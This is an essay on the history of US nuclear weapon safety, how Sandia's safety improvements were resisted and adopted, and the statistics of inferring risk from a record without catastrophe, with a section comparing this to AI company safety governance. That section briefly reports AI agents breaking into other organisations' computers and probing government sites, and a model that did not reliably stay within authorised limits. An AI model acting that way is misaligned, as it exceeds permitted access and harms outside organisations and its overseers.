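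GovAI wants the rules to cover near misses and incidents during training and internal use, where most of the 2026 cases happened. It also recommends trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and honestly. Without such protection, companies have a reason not to be frank. Hoefer explains that a frank report lists what failed and what the engineers knew, which is also what a prosecutor or plaintiff needs. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over Hugging Face. In American aviation since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that reports a near miss within days, while leaving it fully liable for harm to others and for anything it concealed.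 Australia's review recommended exploring such protections, but the November announcement did not include them.

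## How safety improvements were adopted and kept

Engineers who discover a danger still need someone to fund the fix. By about 1972, Sandia had made Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), with its strong and weak links, the standard for new weapons. But in 1990 only half of the weapons in the American stockpile had it, according to Weaver. The engineers had solved the technical problem in a few years, then spent nearly two decades trying to persuade their own managers, two government departments and the armed services to use the solution.

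### Six engineers and a bet

In 1965 Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's branch in Livermore, California, wrote a paper arguing that the laboratory should reform its approach to weapon safety. Stevens recounts that a manager, Don Cotter, withdrew it and told Brumleve to replace his generalities with specific cases. Brumleve rewrote it, but his department manager, Bob Peurifoy, who later led the campaign to fix the old weapons, declined to approve the new version for publication.

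Jack Howard, the vice president for weapon development, sent Brumleve's report to selected reviewers anyway. In late February 1968, about five weeks after the Thule crash, Howard called together Sandia's directors, managers and safety supervisors for what Stevens believes was management's first review of nuclear safety. Brumleve was the only ordinary staff member there.

That summer, nuclear safety became its own department, with Stevens in charge. He asked Howard for two years of funding and about half a dozen engineers, whom he could approve by name. In return, the group would find a way to make weapons safer by orders of magnitude, or go back to ordinary development work. Stevens was later unsure whether Howard had ever seen this as a bet, but he ran the department as if it were one. Stan Spray led the engineers who looked for the new approach. Sandia had recently begun to advertise vacancies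 internally, so other departments could not easily stop their staff from joining the group.

The engineers first tried to find every way a weapon's electrical system could fail. They wanted a contractor to help without handling secrets, so they drew the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, with switches much like those of an early nuclear weapon. Preliminary runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer suggested that even the stove had far too many failure paths to examine. This helped convince Stevens that safety should depend on a few parts whose behaviour anyone could check. He wanted his engineers to put the hardware on a table, state how it would behave, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong.

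Accounts differ on how independent the group was. Wolfgang calls it the Independent Safety Assessment Group, and some Sandia managers thought of it as the laboratory's "conscience" or "police". Stevens writes that he gave it neither job. By his account, the department had its own staff and money and could look for safety problems. His engineers developed and promoted safety features and advised the weapon projects, but they did not certify weapons and could not stop one from going ahead. Responsibility for safety stayed with each project's engineers and their managers, up to Sandia's president. Stevens is probably the better witness, since he set the rules, though he was writing some thirty years later.

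It did not need that power when a repair was cheap. In one test, the engineers sent a very high current through a circuit board from the warhead of the Walleye, a guided bomb. The plastic around the board charred and metal splattered, which created new electrical paths. Sandia's managers immediately urged the government to stop production and recall the warheads, of which the factory had delivered only about five. Engineers then added fuses to the design.

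### The Fowler letter

Many older bombs had similar weaknesses, and some sat on aircraft ready to take off at short notice. Peurifoy became a director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year, he had concluded from Spray's tests that the weapons carried by aircraft needed urgent attention. He proposed fitting ENDS to four older types of bomb, and Glenn Fowler, the vice president above him, agreed.

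Sandia's top managers heard the proposal on 1 February 1974. Two other vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, opposed it. They argued that a refit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the laboratory should spend its resources on research. Howard, who had backed the safety department from the start, apparently stayed out of the argument.

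In April, Fowler and Peurifoy took the plan to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the weapons programme at Sandia's parent agency in Washington. He listened but gave them no support. On 15 November, Fowler sent Graves a formal letter asking for a ten-year programme to retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four more with new designs. In the meantime, Fowler wanted the government to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk, and to keep these weapons on alert aircraft only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Graves had heard most of this in April, but the letter put it on record, so nobody who had received it could claim ignorance if one of the bombs went off.

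By then, Don Cotter, who had withdrawn Brumleve's paper nine years earlier, held Carl Walske's old post at the Pentagon. He and Graves came to Sandia to see Spray's burned circuit boards and reportedly became so angry that, in Stevens's words, "their comments defied reason". According to the National Security Archive, defence officials saw the display as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. They responded to the letter mainly by asking for a detailed study of each weapon.

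In May 1975 the Pentagon approved a joint review of the whole stockpile. The studies were good, and Stevens credits this to the services and laboratories, which chose people for their technical skill, and to Spray and a colleague, who persuaded everyone to use one definition of modern safety standards. Richard Brodie, a retired Air Force colonel who had joined Sandia, then used the results to plan which weapons to retire, refit or replace first. His plan needed no more factory capacity than the government already expected to have.

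The Pentagon endorsed the goal in March 1979, more than four years after Fowler's letter. It accepted only two of the proposed refits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. Three refits eventually went ahead, and changes in deployment and early retirements met the plan's objectives for six weapons.

### Why so many people said no

Some of the resistance was reasonable. Refitting a finished bomb takes money and factory time that could go into a new one, so it made sense to wait if a replacement was on the way. But the replacement might never arrive. The B77, the only new weapon in development when Fowler wrote his letter, was supposed to have ENDS from the start, but the government cancelled it in December 1977 because it cost too much. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory blamed ENDS for pricing new weapons "out of the market". Later reviews blamed the bomb's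 many new technologies.

Commanders worried, as usual, that another switch might turn a weapon into a dud. Fowler's interim advice would also have taken bombs off alert aircraft, and the purpose of an alert was to have weapons ready. An officer who accepted the advice would have immediately given up some readiness for protection against an accident that might never happen.

Pride also contributed to the resistance. In the 1950s, Sandia engineers described a safety device to the military as a "goofproofer", because it guarded against mistakes by the people who handled the weapon. According to the National Security Archive, Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The vice presidents who worried about Sandia's reputation in 1974 were similarly defensive about their own organisation.

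The agencies also disagreed about who should have a say in weapons safety. The armed services held the weapons, while a civilian agency designed them and thought it shared responsibility for their safety. In the late 1970s, an Army official repeatedly declined to approve an agreement that would have put this shared responsibility in writing. Stevens notes with some bitterness that the same man was still working on nuclear safety committees about 15 years later.

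All these objections carried more weight because there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Weaver quotes the military calling such an explosion "essentially impossible" after one accident, and notes that people could cite the record to argue that existing methods worked. An engineer could use a charred circuit board to show that a detonation was possible, but not how likely it was.

### The missile that stayed on alert

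The longest dispute was over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that B-52 bombers carried. By 1989, Sandia had been concerned about the missile's warhead for some 15 years. In February 1988, Peurifoy wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programme, to arrange a briefing on the older weapons, but got no reply. A few weeks later, Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the problem with the under secretary of energy, who agreed that it was serious and told him that Wade was the right person to deal with it.

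One of Welber's last acts as president was to sign another warning letter. His staff had drafted it for the under secretary, but Welber softened the wording and sent it to Wade instead, to stay on good terms with the office directly above Sandia. Wade did not answer that letter either.

Meanwhile, a panel led by a consultant named Gordon Moe was reviewing how the Energy Department managed weapon safety. It concluded in 1988 that attention to safety had waned and that the risk of an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until the government dealt with the problems. In April 1989, Senator John Glenn happened to be in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague and spent half a day at Sandia, where he heard Peurifoy's briefing. He asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problems, and said he would raise them when the two met.

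The Energy Department then rehired Moe to brief Watkins and the new defense secretary, Dick Cheney. Moe insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy's boss refused to approve the travel money. Narath, who had opposed the refit in 1974 and was now Sandia's president, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting that day but gave way after some discussion.

On 25 May 1990, the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missile on alert despite doubts about its safety. Within about two weeks, Cheney ordered crews to unload it temporarily. The House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to examine the safety of the stockpile. In July a joint study by the two departments found the missile's safety inadequate, and in December Cheney permanently banned loading it in peacetime.

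Drell's panel published its report a few days later. Greg Mello, a critic of the weapons laboratories, summarises it in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), a paper for a campaign group. According to Mello, the panel found that some weapons were less safe from accidental detonation than people had thought, and that most lacked the latest protection against scattering plutonium.

Moe's persistence apparently annoyed the military customers his firm depended on. He left the firm and took a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Other critics did better. Richard Shay, a civilian official, had earlier refused to accept the Navy's partial remedy for a flaw that might have let a sailor launch a Polaris missile. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes to its fleet, but Shay still got a pay rise.

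### What changed decisions

By 1990, about 5,000 people had seen Spray's briefing on the burned parts. It persuaded many engineers, and Moe and Drell would have had much less evidence without the tests behind it. But it did not persuade Cotter and Graves, who had the power to act in 1974. A demonstration seems to be most persuasive to people who are not responsible for the thing that has just failed.

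Moe, Drell and the journalists were outsiders who could reach people whom Sandia could not. Drell's colleagues on the panel were a Nobel laureate and a former director of Pentagon research, so officials could hardly dismiss them as ill-informed. The National Security Archive gives much of the credit for the SRAM-A decision to Congress and the press. Stevens thinks it "nonsensical" to credit the laboratory directors' testimony to Congress that spring, and he had heard that Narath felt "blindsided" by the affair. Publicity seems to have mattered at the end, since Moe had already been trying to convince officials, but Cheney acted only after the article appeared. He could act so quickly because others had spent years collecting the evidence.

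Publicity had also helped in the late 1960s, when the Army planned to put nuclear-armed defensive missiles near large cities. After the accidents at Palomares and Thule, people near Chicago and Boston and their representatives in Congress asked more questions about safety than Army officers had expected. The Army asked for a handbook to answer them. Work on it combined Los Alamos's knowledge of how plutonium affects health with Sandia's knowledge of how it spreads. This gave engineers a much better estimate of the danger of an accident that scattered plutonium.

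The civilian agency also encouraged safety improvements by changing its own practice first. In the 1970s, a study of how it moved nuclear weapons compared possible safety measures by how much each would reduce the risk. Crashes during take-off and landing turned out to be the main danger, so the agency stopped flying weapons that contained plutonium and bought specially protected trucks. Stevens thought setting such an example was one of the most effective ways to influence the military.

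But the biggest change in the stockpile came from retiring weapons. As the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large reductions, and in 1991 both announced that they would take nuclear weapons off alert bombers. By 1995, according to Mello, the remaining American weapons without ENDS were being phased out. Many of the weapons that Peurifoy wanted to fix became safe because they were no longer needed and were retired.

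### A benefit nobody can see

Everybody wanted to prevent an accidental detonation, but it took great effort to get safety improvements adopted because an official who refused to fund them was unlikely to see an accident while in the job. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the old bombs together had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of detonating accidentally, and that a refit would have made the risk negligible. An official who refused to pay for the refit and moved on after three years would have had a 99.7 per cent chance of leaving before a detonation. An official who paid for it would probably have left with the same clean record and a smaller budget. Even if officials had refused for 30 years, there would have been a 97 per cent chance of no detonation in that time.

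So the people who pay for prevention can rarely show what the money achieved. The cost appears in this year's budget, while the benefit is spread over decades and over millions of people who will never know they were in danger. If the refit works, nothing happens, and somebody will eventually ask whether it was necessary. Raising a problem is also more likely to draw criticism than ignoring it. Peurifoy was sure to annoy his colleagues by speaking up, while those who ignored him would have been blamed only after an unlikely disaster.

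Fowler's letter made refusal slightly riskier for the people who received it, because investigators would have looked for it first after an explosion. The Pentagon might not have agreed to the joint review without it. In 1989 Sandia's lawyers examined whether the laboratory had done enough over the years to tell the government about its concerns, and concluded that it had. That was a fair finding, but the SRAM-A was still on alert, which shows the limits of documenting concerns.

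### How attention faded

The reforms did not last long. On Moe's advice, the government set up a high-level committee in 1989 to bring safety problems to the people in charge of nuclear weapons. Stevens found from its attendance lists that the agencies sent increasingly junior people. In January 1994, Richard Hahn, who represented the Energy Department on the committee, objected to a plan to merge it with a more general one. The merger went ahead that summer in the name of efficiency. Stevens feared that safety would be neglected whenever the people responsible for it also had more urgent work.

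Something similar happened inside Sandia. Peurifoy retired in April 1991. Later that year, Narath abolished the rank of department manager, and the head of nuclear safety, Jim Ney, had to accept a demotion to keep working on safety. Narath put the new safety centre under a materials scientist who had led an excellent investigation of an explosion on the battleship *Iowa* but had no experience of developing weapons.

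Work on new weapon designs stopped in the early 1990s, and experienced engineers retired or moved to other work. In the mid-2000s, Sandia began refurbishing a submarine missile warhead, the W76-1. According to Weaver, the new engineers had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices before they could make their own. A drawing shows where a part goes, but often not which accident it guards against, so an engineer may remove it to save weight or money. Even Brodie's history of the safety programme, which Stevens considered the best overview available, contained no references. Stevens later began a project to make the sources easier to find.

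Procedures can decay as well. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The crews did not know that the missiles carried nuclear warheads, and according to the National Security Archive, the missiles were left unguarded for hours. The warheads' safety features were presumably working, but guards, inventories and the two-person rule protect a weapon only if people know it is there. The incident led to a major shake-up of the Air Force's leadership, another case in which public embarrassment led to changes that routine checks had not.

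The following year, a maintenance crew went into a Minuteman silo in Wyoming to check a faulty sensor. They found that a fire had burned through its wires five days earlier without anyone noticing. According to Weaver, the causes included a power interruption, a battery charger that leaked hydrogen, and a flammable shotgun case. The warhead was undamaged. Both events would have counted as successes in a record that listed only nuclear explosions.

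### How safe is safe enough?

By the 1990s, some critics thought the laboratories were asking for too much in the name of safety. Mello argues that a weapon built to destroy cities can never be fully safe, so a programme to make it safe can go on absorbing money "without clear results". He points out that the laboratories had lost their main job of designing new weapons, and that safety gave them another. He wanted the government to seek an optimum level of safety instead of a maximum.

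Mello gives the example of the W88, a submarine missile warhead. Replacing its conventional explosive with a less sensitive one would have cost more than $3 billion, and a Navy admiral told the Senate that it would not improve safety. A redesigned warhead might also be less reliable, because the United States had stopped nuclear testing. Building it would create waste, expose workers to radiation and perhaps encourage other countries to develop weapons. Drell himself had come to think that these drawbacks outweighed the benefits of redesigning the nuclear parts.

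Peurifoy in 1974 and Mello in 1995 could both have been right, because the value of a refit depends mostly on how dangerous the weapons are beforehand. Take the invented 1 in 1,000 chance per year again, and suppose that the explosion would kill a million people, for an average of 1,000 deaths a year. A $3 billion refit that worked for 30 years would prevent about 30,000 deaths on average, at a cost of $100,000 each. Now suppose that the weapons already meet Walske's limit of one in a million per accident and have one accident a year. The average is then one death a year, so the same refit would prevent at most 30 deaths on average, at a cost of at least $100 million each.

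Mello relied heavily on officials who had told Congress that the stockpile was safe, and officials had said much the same in the 1960s. But by 1995 much better engineering backed those assurances, and Drell, who had criticised the stockpile five years earlier, supported Mello's main point.

Weaver reports that few specialists at a 2012 workshop worried much about the safety of existing warheads, and one said that it "is not something I lose sleep over". They were more concerned about cost, command and control, and security, including cyberattacks. Weaver accepts that safety is fairly mature but wants research to continue, since most engineers in the 1950s also believed that their designs were safe. Sandia funds some of this research separately from its weapon programmes, because no single programme wants to fund an idea that may take many years to develop. This seems a sensible compromise,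 because it keeps people with the right skills employed without requiring the government to rebuild a warhead for each new idea.

### Who can stop an AI project?

An AI company's internal safety team is in a similar position to Stevens's department. It can run tests and advise executives, but those executives also want to release the model. Sandia's engineers had an advantage because a separate government department was also responsible for the problem. When one set of officials stopped answering letters, Moe and Glenn could go to others. A safety team whose chief executive is not interested may have nobody else to go to.

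A company can try to solve this by promising in advance to stop. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning resembles the military's case for readiness, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival get ahead. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so if each adopted this rule, none would have to stop when they were all in the greatest hurry.

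Yet both leading companies did pause some work that summer, after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, restarting that run on 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

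These pauses did delay the companies' work, but like the end of airborne alert after Thule, they came only after something had gone wrong. In each case, the company decided when to stop and would decide when it was safe to continue. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That is closer to the Walleye recall, since the company acted on test results before the product reached the public.

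Other commitments would give outsiders a role. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies would be policing themselves, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law.

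| Measure | Who decides that it applies | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | The company | Criticism, and harm if the danger is real |
| Embedded evaluators | The company that invites them | A broken promise |
| White House accord | Each company that signs | Political displeasure, but no legal penalty |
| Illinois's audit law | The state | A breach of the law |

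The pauses took effect at once, because each needed only a decision by one company. OpenAI's new safety reviews were also in place by mid-November. Evaluators and auditors are harder to judge by when they start work, because so much depends on the terms they work under. An embedded evaluator would have more time than the six days the Hugging Face investigators got, but would still need access to unfinished models and permission to publish unwelcome findings.

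Funding can also bias an auditor. One whom the company chooses and pays has a reason not to find too many problems, while an evaluator whose next grant depends on public alarm may have a reason to find more. Drell's panel avoided most of this problem because Congress appointed it and its members already had secure reputations. Governments could do something similar by choosing the auditors themselves and charging the companies for the work. They could also require companies to send their safety teams' written objections to the auditor, so that an engineer in Peurifoy's position would not have to rely on a senator happening to visit.

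## What decades without a catastrophe prove

Officials who turned down safety improvements could always reply that no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. That record is evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence than most people expect, and its strength can be calculated.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every accident has the same chance p of causing a nuclear detonation, and that one accident has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through n accidents without a detonation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have given this clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value they still allow is the one for which

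(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, if they have more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 100 operations may still have a death rate of 3 per cent.

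The United States acknowledges 32 nuclear weapon accidents, just enough for the rule to apply. That record is consistent with a chance of detonation of up to about 9 per cent per accident, about 90,000 times Walske's limit of one in a million. Supporting that limit from the record alone would require about 3 million accidents without a detonation, or 3 million years at the Cold War rate of roughly one accident a year.

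The rule also applies to nuclear war. The 77 years without one since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 are consistent with a risk of up to about 4 per cent a year. The table shows how likely the same record would be at other levels of risk.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

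Decades without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, but they give little reason to favour 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent, because such a record is only twice as likely at the lower risk.

A clean record is most useful as evidence against high estimates of risk. Martin Hellman, the Stanford engineer who reconstructed the 1957 limits, noted on the Federation of American Scientists site that existing estimates put the risk of nuclear terrorism at roughly 10 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of no attack in the 25 years since September 2001 would have been only 7 per cent. Those estimates were probably too high, or the risk has fallen since.

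### Starting from a prior belief

The rule of three gives an upper bound, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 out of 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old agent's, though all the evidence about the new agent is favourable. Few doctors would use that figure as their estimate, because they already know roughly how risky such substances are.

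A Bayesian estimate includes this knowledge. One convenient method, which uses the beta distribution, treats a person's prior belief as an imaginary record of a detonations in a + b accidents. After n real accidents without a detonation, the estimated chance for the next accident is

a / (a + b + n)

The table applies this to the 32 accidents.

| Prior belief | Imaginary record | Estimate after 32 accidents | 95% upper bound |
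|---|---|---|---|
| Any probability is equally likely | 1 detonation in 2 accidents | 1 in 34 | 8.7% |
| No opinion, by another standard formula | 0.5 in 1 | 1 in 66 | 5.8% |
| About one in a thousand | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,032 | 0.29% |
| About one in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,032 | 0.0003% |

The first two rows use priors meant to assume nothing, yet one estimate is twice the other. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is really neutral when the event has never happened. In the last two rows, 32 accidents barely change the estimate. Someone who believes the probability is one in a million therefore has to defend that figure with furnace tests and circuit diagrams, because the accident record can neither confirm nor refute it.

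Winkler and his co-authors also warn against choosing a pessimistic figure to be on the safe side. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare genetic disorder in a trial screening programme, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Her chance of having the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the test had not yet given a false positive. The rule of three's upper bound for that rate put her chance at about 2 per cent, while their best estimate put it at about 5 per cent, so the cautious figure made the illness look less likely. An officer who assumes a warning sensor has the highest plausible false-alarm rate would make the same mistake, because a real attack would then look more like a false alarm.

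*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that pessimism compounds when analysts multiply several such bounds to get the risk of a whole chain of events. The result is therefore more cautious than its 95 per cent label suggests.

### Bombs that could not have exploded

The calculations so far wrongly assume that all the accidents were equally dangerous and independent of one another. Ilnyckyj (2025) writes in *Nuclear Weapon Risks Briefing* that in 1947 David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had to tell President Truman that the country had no working bombs, only "piles of pieces". Aircraft often carried later bombs without their nuclear capsules, and Weaver writes that the early accidents posed no risk of a nuclear detonation. If half of the 32 accidents posed no such risk, only 16 count, and the upper bound rises from 9 to 17 per cent.

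Other weapons were more dangerous than average. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner cited by Ilnyckyj, described bombs on American fighters in Okinawa that were not one-point safe. An average over such different weapons does not describe any of them very well.

The bound would fall to about 1 in 400 per weapon if we counted each of the 1,200 or more weapons involved in accidents and incidents up to March 1968, rather than each accident. But the mild incidents provide little evidence, and four bombs in one burning aircraft are not four independent trials.

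Nearly all the listed accidents happened before any weapon had Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS). Modern warheads may well be thousands of times safer than the bombs at Goldsboro, but almost none of the evidence for this comes from accidents.

Some years are also more dangerous than others. The rule of three still limits the average risk, but it cannot show how that risk was spread across the years. A 50 per cent chance of war in October 1962 and no risk in any other year would easily fit the record. Participants in the Cuban missile crisis that month disagreed about the odds. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later thought the chance of nuclear war might have been as high as one in 100.

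### What near misses add

A near miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not. Simply counting near misses does not improve the bound on the rate of catastrophe, even though they are much more common than catastrophes. If there were k near misses in T years, they happened at a rate of k/T a year. None became a catastrophe, so by the rule of three the chance that any given one would is at most about 3/k. Multiplying the two gives 3/T, the same bound as before, because k cancels out.

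Near misses are informative when investigators find out how much protection was left. Suppose engineers believe a bomb has four independent barriers, each of which fails in one crash out of 100, so they expect all four to fail in one crash out of 100 million. A colleague argues that a mid-air break-up knocks out three of the barriers together, and that this happens in one crash out of ten. Then a crash defeats those three. That result is 100,000 times more likely on the colleague's theory, so an engineer who gave the theory one chance in 1,000 should now be about 99 per cent sure of it. If the fourth barrier still fails one time in 100, the estimated chance of a detonation in a crash rises to about 1 in 1,000, even though the bomb did not go off.

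People can interpret the same near miss in opposite ways. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* notes that historians have found many moments in the Cuban missile crisis that could have led to nuclear war, and that these can be taken as evidence of the risk that deterrence will fail. High-reliability theorists would take the same moments as evidence that the safeguards worked.

The physicist Richard Feynman objected to the optimistic reading after the *Challenger* accident. In a passage quoted by Weaver, he wrote that in Russian roulette, surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". This is right if the player knows how many chambers are loaded. Nobody knows the odds with nuclear weapons, so each safe year is some evidence that the risk is low, but this evidence is weak and easy to overrate. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *99.9% Safe Maneuvers* compares trust in deterrence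 to trust in a flying manoeuvre that goes well 999 times out of 1,000. A pilot who does it 100 times has a 90 per cent chance of a perfect record, and will probably credit skill. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of survival falls to 37 per cent.

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that luck was necessary to avoid some nuclear explosions. He calls an outcome lucky if the measures meant to control nuclear weapons did not bring it about, including when those measures failed and no disaster followed. He also argues that officials and scholars who overlook luck become too confident that they can manage the next crisis.

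This definition is useful because historians can apply it to one event at a time. At Goldsboro, the last safety switch worked, so the outcome owed much to control, though it was luck that no stray signal turned the switch. The officer who stopped the fighters at Volk Field in 1962 was improvising, so by Pelopidas's definition that outcome was mostly luck. Cases like Petrov's are harder to classify, because a trained officer used his judgement against the procedure.

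### How likely is nuclear war?

Because the record alone settles so little, some researchers break the path to nuclear war into steps and estimate the probability of each. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) considers only a crisis over Cuba and divides the path into four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war.

Hellman counted three possible initiating events in 50 years, or 6 per cent a year. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) lists them as the American missiles in Turkey, threats in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis, so he put the chance of that step at one in three. For the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon he took 10 to 50 per cent, based partly on what happened in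 1962. Multiplying these gives

0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.2 to 1 per cent a year

for the first use of a nuclear weapon. Hellman compares the risk of full-scale war to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a failure rate of 0.0001 per cent a year. That works out at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year, which implies that he also gave the last step a chance of 10 to 50 per cent. He calls the result a lower bound, because it leaves out every path to war that does not start with Cuba.

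The calculation rests on very few events. Three events in 50 years are compatible with a true rate between about 1 and 18 per cent a year. Whether a missile defence plan belongs on the list is also a matter of opinion. One major crisis without nuclear use provides almost no evidence about the next, since by the 5 per cent convention it is compatible with any chance of nuclear use up to 95 per cent.

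Hellman acknowledges some of these problems. He writes that a cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises come in every degree of danger and human behaviour matters at each step. He thinks a crude estimate can still be useful if it is within a factor of ten or a hundred of the true risk. This is a fair defence, because governments could reasonably worry about other things if the risk were one in 100 million a year, but not if it were one in 100. Applying the 1957 report's reasoning, Hellman found that an "acceptable" risk of full-scale war would be about 0.0005 per cent a year. His own estimate is at least 100 times higher, so even a large error would not change the conclusion that the risk is too high.

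His later figures are more alarming. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) likens the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to the world playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing it every year. With a six-chamber revolver, that means a risk of about 1 per cent a year before the war and 17 per cent a year during it. The second figure is hard to believe, but three years of war without a nuclear war do little to refute it, because the chance of that happening would still have been 58 per cent.

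Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler studied a narrower danger, a war that starts because American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, combine two methods. A fault tree maps the combinations of failures that could produce a mistaken launch. A Poisson process treats false alarms as arriving at random, but at a steady average rate. If serious false alarms arrive at a rate of λ a year and leaders would respond to each with probability q, the yearly risk of war is

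P = 1 − e^(−λq)

The rate of alarms is easier to estimate than the chance that leaders would launch after one. The four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 work out at about 2.7 a year, though Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) note in their *Appendix and Supplement* that public data on how often these conferences took place is limited. At that rate, if leaders would launch after one such alarm in 1,000, the risk is about 0.3 per cent a year. If they would launch after one in 100,000, it is a hundred times lower. None of the four alarms reached the president, but four cases are too few to rule out even a 50 per cent chance that the next would.

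So any total from this kind of model has a very wide range. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Halving the number of false alarms roughly halves the risk, whatever the value of q, while longer decision times help only if leaders use the extra minutes to check the alarm. The absence of full-scale nuclear war since 1949 cannot narrow these estimates much, because the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 98 per cent at the bottom of Hellman's range and 68 per cent at the top.

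### Do survivors see a biased record?

Some philosophers and scientists think a record without catastrophe is even weaker evidence of safety, because people can only look back on a past they survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this idea to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

In their main example, a vast eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 such planets, the volcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 50 per cent, which is 5.5 times higher. If eruptions always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have one in its past.

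This argument applies only to catastrophes that leave no observers. An accidental detonation in North Carolina might have killed a great many people, but historians would have survived to record it. The same is true of most nuclear wars. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving a nuclear war, the factor of 5.5 in the example would fall to less than 1.06. So survivor bias cannot explain why history records no accidental nuclear detonations.

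In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the bias does not distort estimates of extinction risks either. Thomas agrees that survivors see unusually few eruptions for any given level of danger, but survival is also evidence that the danger is low, and the two effects cancel out.

If we add another 1,000 imaginary planets where the chance of an eruption is only 1 per cent, about 991 of them still have people, compared with 550 of the dangerous ones. If the two kinds seemed equally likely at first, anyone alive should therefore think their planet is 1.8 times as likely to be safe as dangerous. Finding no past eruption raises this factor only slightly, to 1.98, because most survivors on dangerous planets find none either. But we also get 1.98 by ignoring survival and dividing the chance of no eruption on a safe planet, 99 per cent, by the chance on a dangerous one, 50 per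 cent, so none of the evidence is lost.

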